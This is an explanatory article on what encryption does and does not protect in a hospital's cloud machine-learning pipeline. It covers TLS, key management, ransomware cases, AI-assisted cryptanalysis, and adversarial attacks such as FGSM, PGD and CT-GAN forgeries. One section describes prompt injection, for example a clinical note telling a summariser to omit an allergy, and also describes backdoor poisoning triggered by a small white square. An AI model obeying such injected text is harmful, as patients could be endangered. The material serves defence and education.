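# What encryption does and does not secure in cloud-hosted machine learning for healthcare

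## How does encryption work in a hospital's cloud machine learning pipeline?

Encryption turns readable data, called plaintext, into ciphertext, which looks like random bytes to anyone without the key. Hospitals rely on it when they put patient records on rented cloud servers. Many of those servers now also train and run machine learning models, which are programs that learn patterns from past records and apply them to new ones. The security regulations under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, define encryption as a process that leaves "a low probability of assigning meaning" to the data without a confidential process or key (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

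Data can need encryption in three states. Encryption at rest covers data on disks, in databases and in backups. Encryption in transit covers data moving across a network. Encryption in use covers data while a processor computes on them, but it requires special cryptography or hardware that ordinary deployments lack.

In this section's example, a hospital sends chest X-rays and clinical notes to the cloud, where it trains an image classifier to flag suspected pneumonia on new X-rays and runs a language model that summarizes a patient's notes for the clinician. One patient's record, consisting of an X-ray and the admission note from the same evening, passes through every part of this system. Where details depend on the provider, the example assumes that the hospital uses Amazon Web Services (AWS), with Amazon S3 for file storage and SageMaker AI for machine learning.

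### Authenticated encryption

Bulk data are almost always encrypted symmetrically, which means the same secret key encrypts and decrypts them. The usual cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other American and allied agencies, calls AES with 256-bit keys the de facto industry standard. Trying all 2^256 possible keys is infeasible, so in practice security depends on who can use the right one.

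Encryption that only keeps data secret does not stop an attacker from changing it. In counter mode, a common way of running AES, the cipher generates a stream of pseudorandom bits from the key and combines it with the plaintext bit by bit, using XOR, to produce the ciphertext. An attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted file. Someone on the network who knew the layout of the image format could brighten chosen pixels of an X-ray without seeing it.

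Authenticated encryption closes the hole. McGrew (2008), in *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption*, sets out the standard interface:

$$\text{Encrypt}(K, N, P, A) \rightarrow C \qquad \text{Decrypt}(K, N, A, C) \rightarrow P \text{ or FAIL}$$

Here *K* is the secret key and *P* the plaintext. *N* is a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. *A* is associated data, which the algorithm authenticates but leaves readable. The output *C* is the ciphertext.

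AWS's key service uses AES-GCM (AES in Galois/Counter Mode), which encrypts data in counter mode and then computes an authentication tag over the ciphertext and the associated data. The tag is a short checksum that depends on the key. On decryption, the receiving software recomputes the tag from the received data. If a single bit of the X-ray has changed, the tags differ and the software returns FAIL instead of an image. An attacker who alters the X-ray can't compute a matching tag without the key.

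In a hospital, the software can supply the patient's record number as the associated data, *A*, both when it encrypts the film and when it decrypts it. If someone moves the ciphertext into another patient's folder in between, the record numbers won't match and decryption will fail.

All this depends on using a different nonce for each film encrypted under the same key. If two films share a key and a nonce, the XOR of their ciphertexts equals the XOR of the films, and with GCM the reuse also helps an attacker forge tags. McGrew also leaves replay protection outside the interface, so an old ciphertext resent unaltered still decrypts correctly unless the surrounding protocol tracks order.

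### From the scanner to the cloud

A patient's record begins as plaintext, including the images a scanner produces for a radiologist to view and the notes a clinician types. Whether the record is encrypted on the hospital's own disks depends on how the IT department set them up.

The hospital's software uploads the data over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" addresses. AWS's *Protecting Data in Transit with Encryption* recommends version 1.3, though the service also accepts 1.2. The current 1.3 standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (July 2026), divides the protocol into a handshake, which sets up keys, and a record protocol, which uses them.

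1. The hospital's software sends a greeting with a random value, the ciphers it supports and a key share. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange the share is $g^a$, where *a* is a fresh secret.
2. The server replies with its own share, $g^b$. Both sides can now compute $g^{ab}$ and derive keys from it. An eavesdropper who saw both shares cannot feasibly do the same. Everything after this step travels encrypted.
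3. The server sends a certificate, which ties its name to a public key, and a signature over the whole handshake made with the matching private key. An impostor could run steps 1 and 2 perfectly well, but could not produce this signature.
4. Each side sends a keyed checksum over the entire handshake, which exposes any tampering with the negotiation.

The software then cuts the X-ray file into records and protects each one separately. TLS 1.3 permits only authenticated encryption, so the GCM check described above (or an equivalent) applies to every record. These protections are designed to hold even against an attacker with complete control of the network. Such an attacker can still see roughly how much data the hospital sends, because TLS does not hide length unless the endpoints add padding.

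TLS always authenticates the server, while authentication of the client is optional. A hospital usually identifies itself with account credentials inside the encrypted channel.

Encryption in transit protects data only between its two endpoints, which are programs rather than institutions. The hospital's endpoint is the upload program. The cloud's endpoint is the front end of the storage service or, for later prediction requests, typically a router in front of the machine running the model. Both endpoints handle the data as plaintext, so any further hop inside the cloud needs its own encryption.

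### Storage and the key management service

Amazon S3 receives the film as plaintext at the end of the TLS connection and encrypts it again while writing it to disk. AWS encrypts every new object this way by default. The hospital could instead encrypt the film before sending it. S3 would then store it like any other file without being able to read it, but the training software would need access to the hospital's key.

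A large archive needs many keys, and those keys need protection too. The common solution is envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts ("wraps") the data key:

$$\text{ciphertext} = \text{Encrypt}(\text{data key}, \text{film}) \qquad \text{wrapped key} = \text{Encrypt}(\text{master key}, \text{data key})$$

The wrapped key can be stored next to the film, since it is useless without the master key. The master key stays in a key management service, a cloud service that stores keys and controls which accounts may use them. At AWS, it never leaves a certified hardware module unencrypted. When software needs a new data key, the service returns two copies, one in plaintext for immediate use and one wrapped for storage. The service keeps no record of data keys, according to AWS's *Generate data keys*. To read the film later, software sends the wrapped key back to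 the service for unwrapping.

Hospital accounts have permission to use the master key, and the storage service decrypts files for them, so nobody at the hospital holds the key itself as they would a password. According to AWS, a caller with valid credentials and the right permissions reads an encrypted file the same way as an unencrypted one. By default, S3 manages the keys, and permission to read the file is enough. If the hospital specifies its own master key in the key management service, the caller needs permission for both the file and the key, so the hospital can also block access by denying use of the key.

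### Training, prediction and logs

A training job runs under an account role with permission to read the archive. The storage service decrypts the films, and the job copies them to the training machines' disks. Those disks are also encrypted, with the hospital's master key if it specified one. Otherwise, according to AWS's *Data protection*, they are encrypted with a key that the system manages. (Some machine types have built-in disks with their own hardware encryption, and the hospital's key can't be used on those.) The training software then loads the films into memory as plaintext.

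Large training jobs run on several machines, and AWS does not encrypt communication between them unless the customer turns encryption on. According to AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job*, this traffic usually consists of model weights (the numbers that a model learns) rather than training data. That limits the exposure, but AWS still advises healthcare customers to turn encryption on, although it makes training take longer for some algorithms.

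Training produces a file of model weights, which SageMaker encrypts by default, according to AWS's *Protect Data at Rest Using Encryption*. Encryption keeps the weights secret on disk, but it does not verify that they are the weights training produced. If an account with write permission replaces the file, the storage service encrypts the replacement too.

Hashes and digital signatures can reveal whether a file has been changed. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same fingerprint. A hospital that records the hash of its model can later check that no byte has changed. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who can overwrite both the model and the recorded hash can make an altered model pass the check. A digital signature removes this weakness. The signer combines the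 hash with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to verify that the holder of the private key approved exactly those bytes. The NSA sheet recommends hashes for data in storage and transport, a signature on the original version of each dataset, and a new signature from whoever makes a later change.

Once the model is in service, a new X-ray arrives over TLS, and the serving software passes it to the classifier in memory. The admission note also arrives over TLS. Software combines it with instructions, passes the combined text to the language model in memory, and returns the summary over TLS.

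Prompts, summaries and error reports also go into logs, and engineers may keep some of them to test the next version of the model. Dhiman (2026), in *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings*, warns that these logs and test sets are new copies of patient data that are easy to overlook. The same is true of vector stores, the search indexes that some assistants use to find relevant notes. These copies may be on encrypted disks, but the people allowed to read a log are often different from those allowed to read a patient's chart.

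| Stop | Ciphertext or plaintext? | Who can use the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Plaintext on scanner and workstation; ciphertext on disk if the hospital turned on disk encryption | The hospital's own systems |
| Upload | Ciphertext on the network, plaintext at both ends | The two TLS endpoints, for that connection only |
| Storage | Ciphertext on disk, plaintext for every authorised reader | The storage service, on behalf of any account with permission |
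| Training: disks | Ciphertext | The cloud service, on behalf of the training job |
| Training: between machines | Plaintext by default, ciphertext if the hospital turns encryption on | The machines in the cluster |
| Training: memory | Plaintext | No key needed |
| Model storage | Ciphertext on disk | The storage service, on behalf of accounts that may read the model |
| Inference | Ciphertext up to the TLS endpoint, plaintext in memory | The TLS endpoints; no key needed in memory |
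| Logging | Ciphertext on disk if the log store encrypts, plaintext for every authorised reader | The log store, on behalf of accounts that may read logs |

### Four security properties and four attacks

HIPAA's regulations define three of the properties these tools are meant to secure. Confidentiality means no unauthorised person or process gets the data. Integrity means nobody has altered or destroyed the data without authority. Availability means authorised people can reach and use the data on demand. Cryptographers add authenticity, which means the data come from their stated source.

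Authenticated encryption provides confidentiality and integrity. It also provides authenticity, but only in the sense that someone holding the key produced the ciphertext. A signature provides integrity and authenticity but not confidentiality. Neither provides availability, and encryption can endanger it, because a hospital that permanently loses its master key also loses every film whose data key was wrapped with it.

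People use "integrity" in two senses. The NSA sheet quotes a broad definition from the US intelligence community, the degree to which data can be trusted given their origin and history. Cryptography provides a narrower assurance, that the data have not changed since a given point. If a radiologist mistakenly labels a film "normal" and then signs the record, the signature can show that the label has not changed since, but the label is still wrong. The sheet also notes that cryptographically secured metadata on a file's origin are not enough on their own to determine whether the content is true.

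That gap matters because some attackers want to change how a model behaves, which they can do without reading any data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines the main methods. An attacker crafts an adversarial input to make a trained model give a wrong or harmful output, for instance by changing an X-ray's pixels too faintly for a radiologist to notice. In prompt injection, the attacker gives a language model text that it follows as an instruction but should treat as data, such as a line in a clinical note telling the summariser to leave out an allergy.

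Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker adds or alters training data to make the resulting model misbehave. Poisoned data can teach a model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small white square in the corner of a film. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, add that the attacker tries to preserve the model's performance on clean data, which makes a backdoor hard to find with ordinary accuracy tests.

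### Computation on decrypted data

In an ordinary deployment, machine learning models train and run on decrypted data. An X-ray classifier multiplies pixel values by learned weights and adds up the results, layer after layer, while a language model first splits its input into words and word fragments. Neither can do anything useful with AES ciphertext, whose bytes bear no usable relation to the original pixels or text. Amanna and Shinde (2025), both of Google Cloud, state in *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* that software must decrypt the data in memory before a generative model can process them. The same is true of the X-ray classifier, both when it learns from old films and when it reads a new one.

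## Which attacks does encryption of stored and transmitted data stop?

Encryption works very well against attackers who steal a disk or tap a network cable, because they never reach the memory where the model processes plaintext.

### Stolen disks and backups

If a thief steals the disk with the hospital's X-ray archive from the data centre, the thief gets only ciphertext and data keys encrypted with a master key that is stored elsewhere. Without the master key, the thief can only guess. A machine that tried a billion billion AES-256 keys every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. The thief does learn roughly how much data the hospital stores.

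Encryption prevents whoever finds a lost backup from reading it, as long as the key is stored somewhere else. If the backup job copies the key file along with the archive, the finder can read everything. Encryption also doesn't protect the data on a laptop stolen while it is running, because the key is in memory. Under US law, a hospital that loses properly encrypted data may not have to notify its patients.

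Whole-disk encryption protects secrecy better than integrity. It usually leaves no room for an authentication tag on each block, so someone who removes a disk, overwrites part of it and returns it may corrupt data without detection. Encrypting individual files with AES-GCM makes such changes detectable.

### Eavesdropping and tampering on the network

An eavesdropper on the hospital's TLS connection can't work out the session keys, so they can't read the film or the note. They can still see the addresses at each end and the timing and size of the transfer, which may be enough to guess that the hospital sent a large imaging study to the cloud at nine in the evening.

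An attacker who controls a router can also change, replay or drop traffic. The tag check detects any change, and the receiver then closes the connection. TLS also prevents replay. It counts the records and uses the count to compute each nonce, so a record that arrives twice or out of order won't decrypt. The attacker can still block the upload by dropping traffic.

An attacker cannot impersonate the cloud service if the hospital's upload program checks the service's certificate. Developers sometimes turn that check off to get past an error during testing. If it stays off, the program will set up a working encrypted connection to the attacker.

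### Fake tumours on CT scans

Hospitals have not always used these protections on their internal networks. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* how an intruder could intercept a CT scan between the scanner and the archive and add or remove a lung tumour before a radiologist saw it. They tested the forgery and the interception separately.

The forgery used generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one neural network generates fake images while a second is trained to tell them from real ones, and the first is trained to produce images that the second mistakes for real. The team trained one GAN to inject tumours and another to remove them. Their program cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the middle, and uses the network to fill the hole to match the surrounding tissue. The team trained the injecting network only on nodules at least 10 mm across, so it fills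 the hole with a large nodule, and trained the removing network on benign nodules under 3 mm. The program then pastes the cube back and adds noise to hide the smoothing caused by rescaling.

The attack used ordinary resources. The training scans were public, and the team flipped, shifted and rotated only 169 nodules to make 11,323 examples for the injecting network. Each network trained for 26 hours on a single graphics card.

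Three radiologists then read 100 scans, 70 of which the team had altered. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with injected tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy. After the team told them about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the injections and 87% of the removals. The warning may have helped less with removals because they left nothing suspicious to re-examine. A leading AI model for lung cancer screening got every altered scan wrong. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because the study covered only three radiologists and one disease, but error rates this high suggest that a hospital can't rely on its radiologists to catch a forgery.

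The team had permission to break into a hospital's radiology department to intercept scans. They waited one night for the cleaning staff to open the doors, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a pocket-sized computer, between the CT scanner's workstation and the picture archive's network. Installation took 30 seconds, and they could control the device from a waiting room about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the images crossed the network twice. One copy went unencrypted to an internal web viewer. The other went to the archive over TLS 1.2, but the team was surprised to find that they could read it too. An auditor who checked only whether the connection used TLS would have missed this. Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff.

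Properly configured encryption on that cable would have stopped the attack. But an attacker can also alter a scan elsewhere, and the right defence depends on where the alteration happens.

| Where the attacker alters the scan | Authenticated encryption between scanner and archive | Digital signature made at the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner's workstation, before signing and sending | No effect | No effect |
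| Network cable, as in the hospital test | Hides the scan and exposes any change | Exposes any change, but leaves the scan readable |
| Archive's storage | No effect | Exposes any change |
| Radiologist's viewing software, after it checks the signature | No effect | No effect |

The signature covers more of the route, but only if the viewing software checks it and rejects scans that fail, and only if the intruder can't use the signing key.

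Mirsky and colleagues learned that hospitals did not commonly encrypt this internal traffic. Some old scanners and databases didn't support encryption, and some hospitals wrongly assumed that a network with no direct internet connection didn't need it. In the example pipeline, a film crosses this internal network before the upload program opens its TLS connection to the cloud, so TLS doesn't protect against changes made to the film before the upload.

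### Stolen credentials

All of these defences work only if the attacker is not authorised to use the encryption keys. S3 decrypts files for any authorised account, so anyone who steals a password or access key can see whatever its owner can.

According to Amanna and Shinde, the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes medical bills and payments, began with compromised credentials for a remote access portal. The portal reportedly lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. The ALPHV/BlackCat ransomware group then moved through the network and eventually deployed ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. Billing and payment across the US healthcare system stalled for weeks.

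Stronger encryption at rest would not have kept out someone with a working login. Amanna and Shinde blame accounts with more access than they needed and weak separation between internal systems, and argue that each further system should have required its own authentication. Both work for Google Cloud and propose an architecture built on its products, but this part of their analysis applies whichever cloud a hospital uses.

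In January 2025 the security company Halcyon described a ransomware campaign that used Amazon S3's built-in encryption instead of its own software. The attackers, whom Halcyon called Codefinger, had obtained AWS access keys with permission to read and write files in S3. S3 lets customers supply an encryption key with each request, and the attackers used this option to save the victims' files again under a key that only they held. AWS discards the key after each request and keeps only a keyed hash, from which nobody can recover the key. The attackers also scheduled the files for deletion within seven days.

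AWS's encryption worked as designed. Without the key, the victims faced the same 2^256 possibilities as a disk thief, and AWS had no copy of the key to give them. A hospital that doesn't use customer-supplied keys can block them in its access policy, and it can keep backups that its everyday accounts cannot overwrite or delete. Credentials that expire after about an hour also give a thief much less time to use them.

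### Recording traffic now and decrypting it later

A hospital can't recall a recording of its network traffic the way it can cancel a stolen password, and health records stay sensitive for decades. A psychiatric history or genetic diagnosis entered in 2026 could still harm the patient or the patient's children in 2070.

In a "store now, decrypt later" attack, someone copies encrypted traffic today and waits for a way to break it. The copy includes both key shares, $g^a$ and $g^b$, because they cross the network before encryption begins. Exposing them is safe only while it is hard to compute *a* from $g^a$. Most connections use an elliptic-curve version of this exchange, where the equivalent calculation is also hard. A large enough quantum computer could do either calculation with Shor's algorithm. The attacker would then compute $g^{ab}$, derive the session keys and decrypt the traffic. Both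 endpoints delete their secrets after the session, but the attacker could recompute them from the copy.

The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for deciding when to worry. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to replace the vulnerable encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break it. Data are at risk if

$$x + y > z$$

If a hospital wants its notes to stay secret for 50 years and needs four years to upgrade its key exchange, the present one would have to remain unbroken for 54 years, and few cryptographers would be confident that it will.

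The rest of the pipeline is less exposed. In the example hospital's storage, AES encrypts both the films and their keys, so someone who steals a disk has no key exchange to attack. The best known quantum search would cut the work of guessing a 256-bit key from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still far too many to carry out. Some backup and file-transfer software also uses RSA, an older public-key method whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes the common arrangement, which is to encrypt a file with AES and then encrypt the AES key with RSA. Anyone who keeps a copy of such a file and later breaks the RSA key can open it.

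Someone who breaks a signature algorithm in 2035 could sign an altered scan and date it 2026, even though a signature contains no secret to recover. A hospital that relies on signatures to show that old records are unaltered will need to sign them again with a newer algorithm before the old one is broken.

### AI-assisted cryptanalysis in 2026

Until this year, discussion of *z* was mostly about quantum computers. AI has now become good at finding mathematical weaknesses in cryptography, and the results so far have very different implications for different parts of a hospital's system.

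Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found. One was on HAWK, a candidate for a new US standard for signatures that quantum computers can't forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000, the model found a hidden symmetry that halves the scheme's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and the method works only on HAWK. No hospital was using HAWK, and signature schemes don't keep data secret, so the attack matters more as a sign that expert review can miss flaws a model finds in days.

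The second attack was on a weakened version of AES. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's safety margin. The model made the best attack on 7 rounds between 200 and 800 times faster, but the attacker must still persuade the victim to encrypt 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) inputs of the attacker's choosing. The attack doesn't work on the full AES-128 or on AES-256, which has 14 rounds, so it gives a hospital no reason to re-encrypt its archive.

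On 19 September, Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896* that he had used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA challenge number. It was the second factoring record in 16 days, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, as Eisele reports. This was better engineering applied to a known method. Real systems use keys of at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site, extrapolates that factoring one would take about 3.5 × 10^10 times as much work, or around 10^12 GPU-years, which is equivalent to a million processors running for a million years. The extrapolation is crude and assumes that nobody finds a better method.

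Breaking RSA-2048 would not let an attacker decrypt recorded TLS 1.3 sessions, because TLS 1.3 uses RSA only for signatures and derives its session keys from a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The attacker could, however, impersonate the server in later sessions.

The news from early December bears more directly on that exchange. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which NIST designed to resist quantum computers.

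*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' attempts to work out the rest. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from the NSA's advice that the discovery may be a non-quantum attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier has heard from a source he considers reliable that one of those curves, P-256, is broken, though cryptographers call a scheme broken long before anyone can attack it in practice. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which received a briefing, advises people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

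If the elliptic-curve reports are right, the hospital's uploads are at risk, because TLS connections commonly use 256-bit curves for their key shares. Anyone who recorded uploads in past years could then read them without a quantum computer. AES looks safer, because the companies and the US government are urging a move to post-quantum cryptography, which replaces key exchange and signatures but keeps AES. That advice would make little sense if AES were the weak part.

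The replacement for the key exchange is ML-KEM, a NIST standard based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems of this type on 30 November, before the joint statement and separately from it. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a review group of outside cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more computing resources against ML-KEM than the best earlier attacks, which were already out of reach. The result weakens the case that larger keys would add much more security against quantum computers. The group expects improvements to the attack but still recommends moving to the new standards, since a much smaller quantum computer would break today's key exchange.

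A hybrid TLS connection runs an elliptic-curve key exchange alongside ML-KEM and derives its session keys from both secrets. Someone who recorded an upload would have to break both to read it. For a hospital with long-lived records, a hybrid seems the obvious choice while both methods are under attack.

### The US timetable for replacement

NIST published its final transition plan in October 2026. After 2030, NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size, meaning it will advise against them but still permit them (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). After 2035, it will disallow them (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*).

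An executive order that President Trump signed in June sets earlier dates for federal agencies' most important systems, which must use post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The order sets no deadline for private hospitals. It does direct the government to help operators of critical infrastructure plan their own migration, according to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*.

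These dates will probably move earlier. On 3 December NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also said a more aggressive timetable would come soon, as Soghoian reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migrations forward to the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports an NSA warning that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". The NSA's advice was mainly for military and classified networks, and nobody has shown that hospital uploads are among the traffic collected. But moving a connection to hybrid key exchange protects only what the hospital sends afterwards, so each year of delay adds a year of uploads that anyone recording them may eventually be able to read.

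A hospital can make that change for its cloud uploads by updating its own software, if the provider supports the new key exchange. Equipment inside the building will take longer. Mirsky and colleagues found that CT scanners rarely received software updates, and a scanner that can't run ordinary TLS is unlikely to run ML-KEM. The hospital may have to put a newer gateway in front of the scanner or wait until it replaces the scanner.

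## Why does an encrypted connection still deliver adversarial inputs?

Even if a hospital moved every connection to post-quantum key exchange, its cloud classifier would still receive exactly the film that the upload program encrypted. If someone had altered the film before encryption to fool the classifier, the altered version would arrive intact.

### The formal argument

Write *x* for the film as a list of pixel values, δ for the attacker's change to those values, and *f* for the classifier. Every authenticated encryption scheme has to be correct, which means that decryption undoes encryption for any key, nonce, associated data and plaintext:

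$$\text{Dec}(K, N, A, \text{Enc}(K, N, P, A)) = P$$

The altered film *x* + δ is a plaintext like any other. Leaving out the key, nonce and associated data for brevity,

$$f(\text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(x+\delta))) = f(x+\delta)$$

The classifier therefore makes the same mistake it would have made without encryption. The authentication tag doesn't expose the change, because the upload program computes the tag over the altered film. Adding more layers of encryption doesn't help either, because TLS, storage encryption and disk encryption each decrypt to the same altered film.

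A stronger cipher couldn't fix this. The correctness condition covers every plaintext, so a scheme that refused to decrypt adversarial films would really be a cipher with a separate detector attached, and the detector would have to do the hard part. (The argument also carries over to computation on ciphertext, where a correct scheme must return the prediction the model would have made on the plaintext.)

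The assumption that matters is that the attacker acts before encryption or is a legitimate user. Authenticated encryption does stop attackers who meet the film only as ciphertext. In the example hospital, that leaves:

- malware on the scanner's workstation or on the computer that runs the upload program
- an outside clinic or other account holder with permission to submit films
- code in a clinician's browser that edits text before the browser encrypts it
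- anyone whose writing ends up in the record, such as a patient filling in a form.

### A worked example with a linear model

A simplified, purely illustrative model shows how a change too faint to see can affect a classifier's output.

Suppose the pneumonia classifier is linear. Its input is a film of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, *s*. It then converts the score to a probability with the logistic function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−s). The mean absolute weight is 0.01. For one patient's film the score is −1.52, so the probability of pneumonia is 0.18.

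The attacker may change each pixel by at most 1/255, which is one step on an 8-bit grey scale. They brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative one, so that every change pushes the score upwards:

$$\Delta s = \frac{1}{255}\sum_i |w_i| = \frac{50{,}176 \times 0.01}{255} \approx 1.97$$

The score rises to 0.45 and the probability to 0.61, so a classifier that flags anything above 0.5 now reports pneumonia. Reversing the signs would hide a pneumonia to which the model had assigned a probability of 0.61.

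Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. If every weight were exactly 0.01 or −0.01, shifting each pixel up or down at random would typically move the score by about 0.009, because most of the shifts would cancel. An attacker who chooses the direction of each shift could move the score 224 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels. A hospital that tests its classifier on slightly noisy films therefore learns very little about how the classifier would respond to an attack.

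### FGSM and PGD

Real image classifiers are deep networks, which aren't linear but behave almost linearly over a small enough change to the input. For such a change, the gradient takes the place of the weights. During training, software calculates how the model's error would change with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker instead calculates how the error would change with each pixel and adjusts the pixels to increase it, leaving the weights unchanged.

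The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, does this in one step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of the model's error, θ is the model's weights, *y* is the correct label, and ε is the budget, the most that any pixel may change. On the linear model above, FGSM reproduces the attack exactly, and no other attack within the budget can move the score further.

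In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection Π clips any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value.

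The best-known early demonstration in medicine is *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, by Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018). They trained classifiers for collapsed lung on chest X-rays, diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs and melanoma on skin photographs. They then ran PGD for 20 steps with a budget of 0.02, which is about five grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell to zero on all three tasks, from 94.9% on the X-rays. The X-ray model's average confidence rose from 96% to 100%, so a rule that sends low-confidence predictions to a human would have let the altered X-rays through.

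Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, note that linear models and other machine learning methods are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. The explanation they find most unifying is that training data contain statistical patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a human. Training rewards only accuracy, so nothing in it favors the shadow a radiologist would look for over a faint texture that happens to accompany it, and an attacker can alter the texture without changing the shadow.

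### Attacks without the model's weights

FGSM and PGD need the gradient, and calculating it directly requires access to the model's weights, which researchers call white-box access. Encryption helps somewhat, because an outsider who can't read the stored weights can't run PGD on the hospital's own model. But there are several ways to attack the model without its weights.

An attacker can train a substitute model and craft the attack on that. Finlayson and colleagues trained a second model with the same architecture as the original, then sent the original the images they had crafted on the second. Accuracy fell to 0.01% on the retinal photographs, 15.1% on the X-rays and 37.9% on the skin photographs. According to Wiedeman and Wang, such attacks transfer because models trained for the same task tend to learn the same fragile patterns. Medical models may be unusually exposed, since developers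 often start from the same few public networks. The technique also works on newer vision-language models, which take both images and text. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes a transferable attack on medical vision-language models that outperformed earlier methods on every model tested, including on chest X-rays.

An attacker can also learn from the model's answers. If a cloud service returns a probability, the attacker can change one pixel slightly, resend the film and see how the probability changes. Repeating this for every pixel of a 224 × 224 film gives an estimate of the whole gradient after 50,177 queries, and methods that change many pixels at once need fewer. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can use a boundary attack, which starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves it gradually towards the original film, checking at each step that the answer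 is still wrong.

*Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* (Qayyum, Ijaz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed early attacks on commercial services. One team used a boundary attack against Clarifai's brand and celebrity recognition models, and others targeted Google's cloud services for video labelling and prediction. None of these services was medical, but the attackers needed only the access that an ordinary customer of a medical service would have. Every query in such an attack travels over a properly encrypted connection.

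An attacker may not need to alter the image file. Finlayson and colleagues also made adversarial patches, which are small images that push the model towards a chosen answer wherever they appear. A patch crafted on the target model cut accuracy on X-rays to zero, and one crafted on a substitute model cut it to 9.7%. Covering the same area with a patch from a genuine image that the model classified very confidently left accuracy at 92.1%, so hiding part of the X-ray did not cause the drop. The team suggests that an ophthalmologist could stick an adversarial patch to the camera lens. The image would then be altered before it existed as data, and a digital signature made by the camera would cover the patch too.

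### Medical imaging results from 2025 and 2026

Newer and larger models are still vulnerable. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model that anyone can download, to answer questions about eight types of medical image. Its accuracy fell from 95.4% on clean images to 26.1% under PGD, and on X-rays alone from 92.2% to 23.5%. The paper gives a budget of 0.01 for the attacks used in training but doesn't give one for the test attacks, so these figures are hard to compare with others.

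The same model without fine-tuning scored 78.0% on clean images and 59.5% under attack. Fine-tuning therefore made the model much more accurate on clean images but also much more vulnerable to attack. A hospital that chose between the two versions by their accuracy on clean images would pick the more vulnerable one.

*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that a one-step gradient attack on DenseNet121, a common image classifier, reduced accuracy more as the attack's budget grew. The test used 150 images and three possible answers. Accuracy was 89.3% on clean images, 62.0% at a budget of 0.021, 43.3% at 0.15 and 34.7% at 0.3, which is no better than guessing. Only the change at 0.021 would be hard to see. Because the test used so few images, the 62.0% could plausibly be anything from 54% to 70%.

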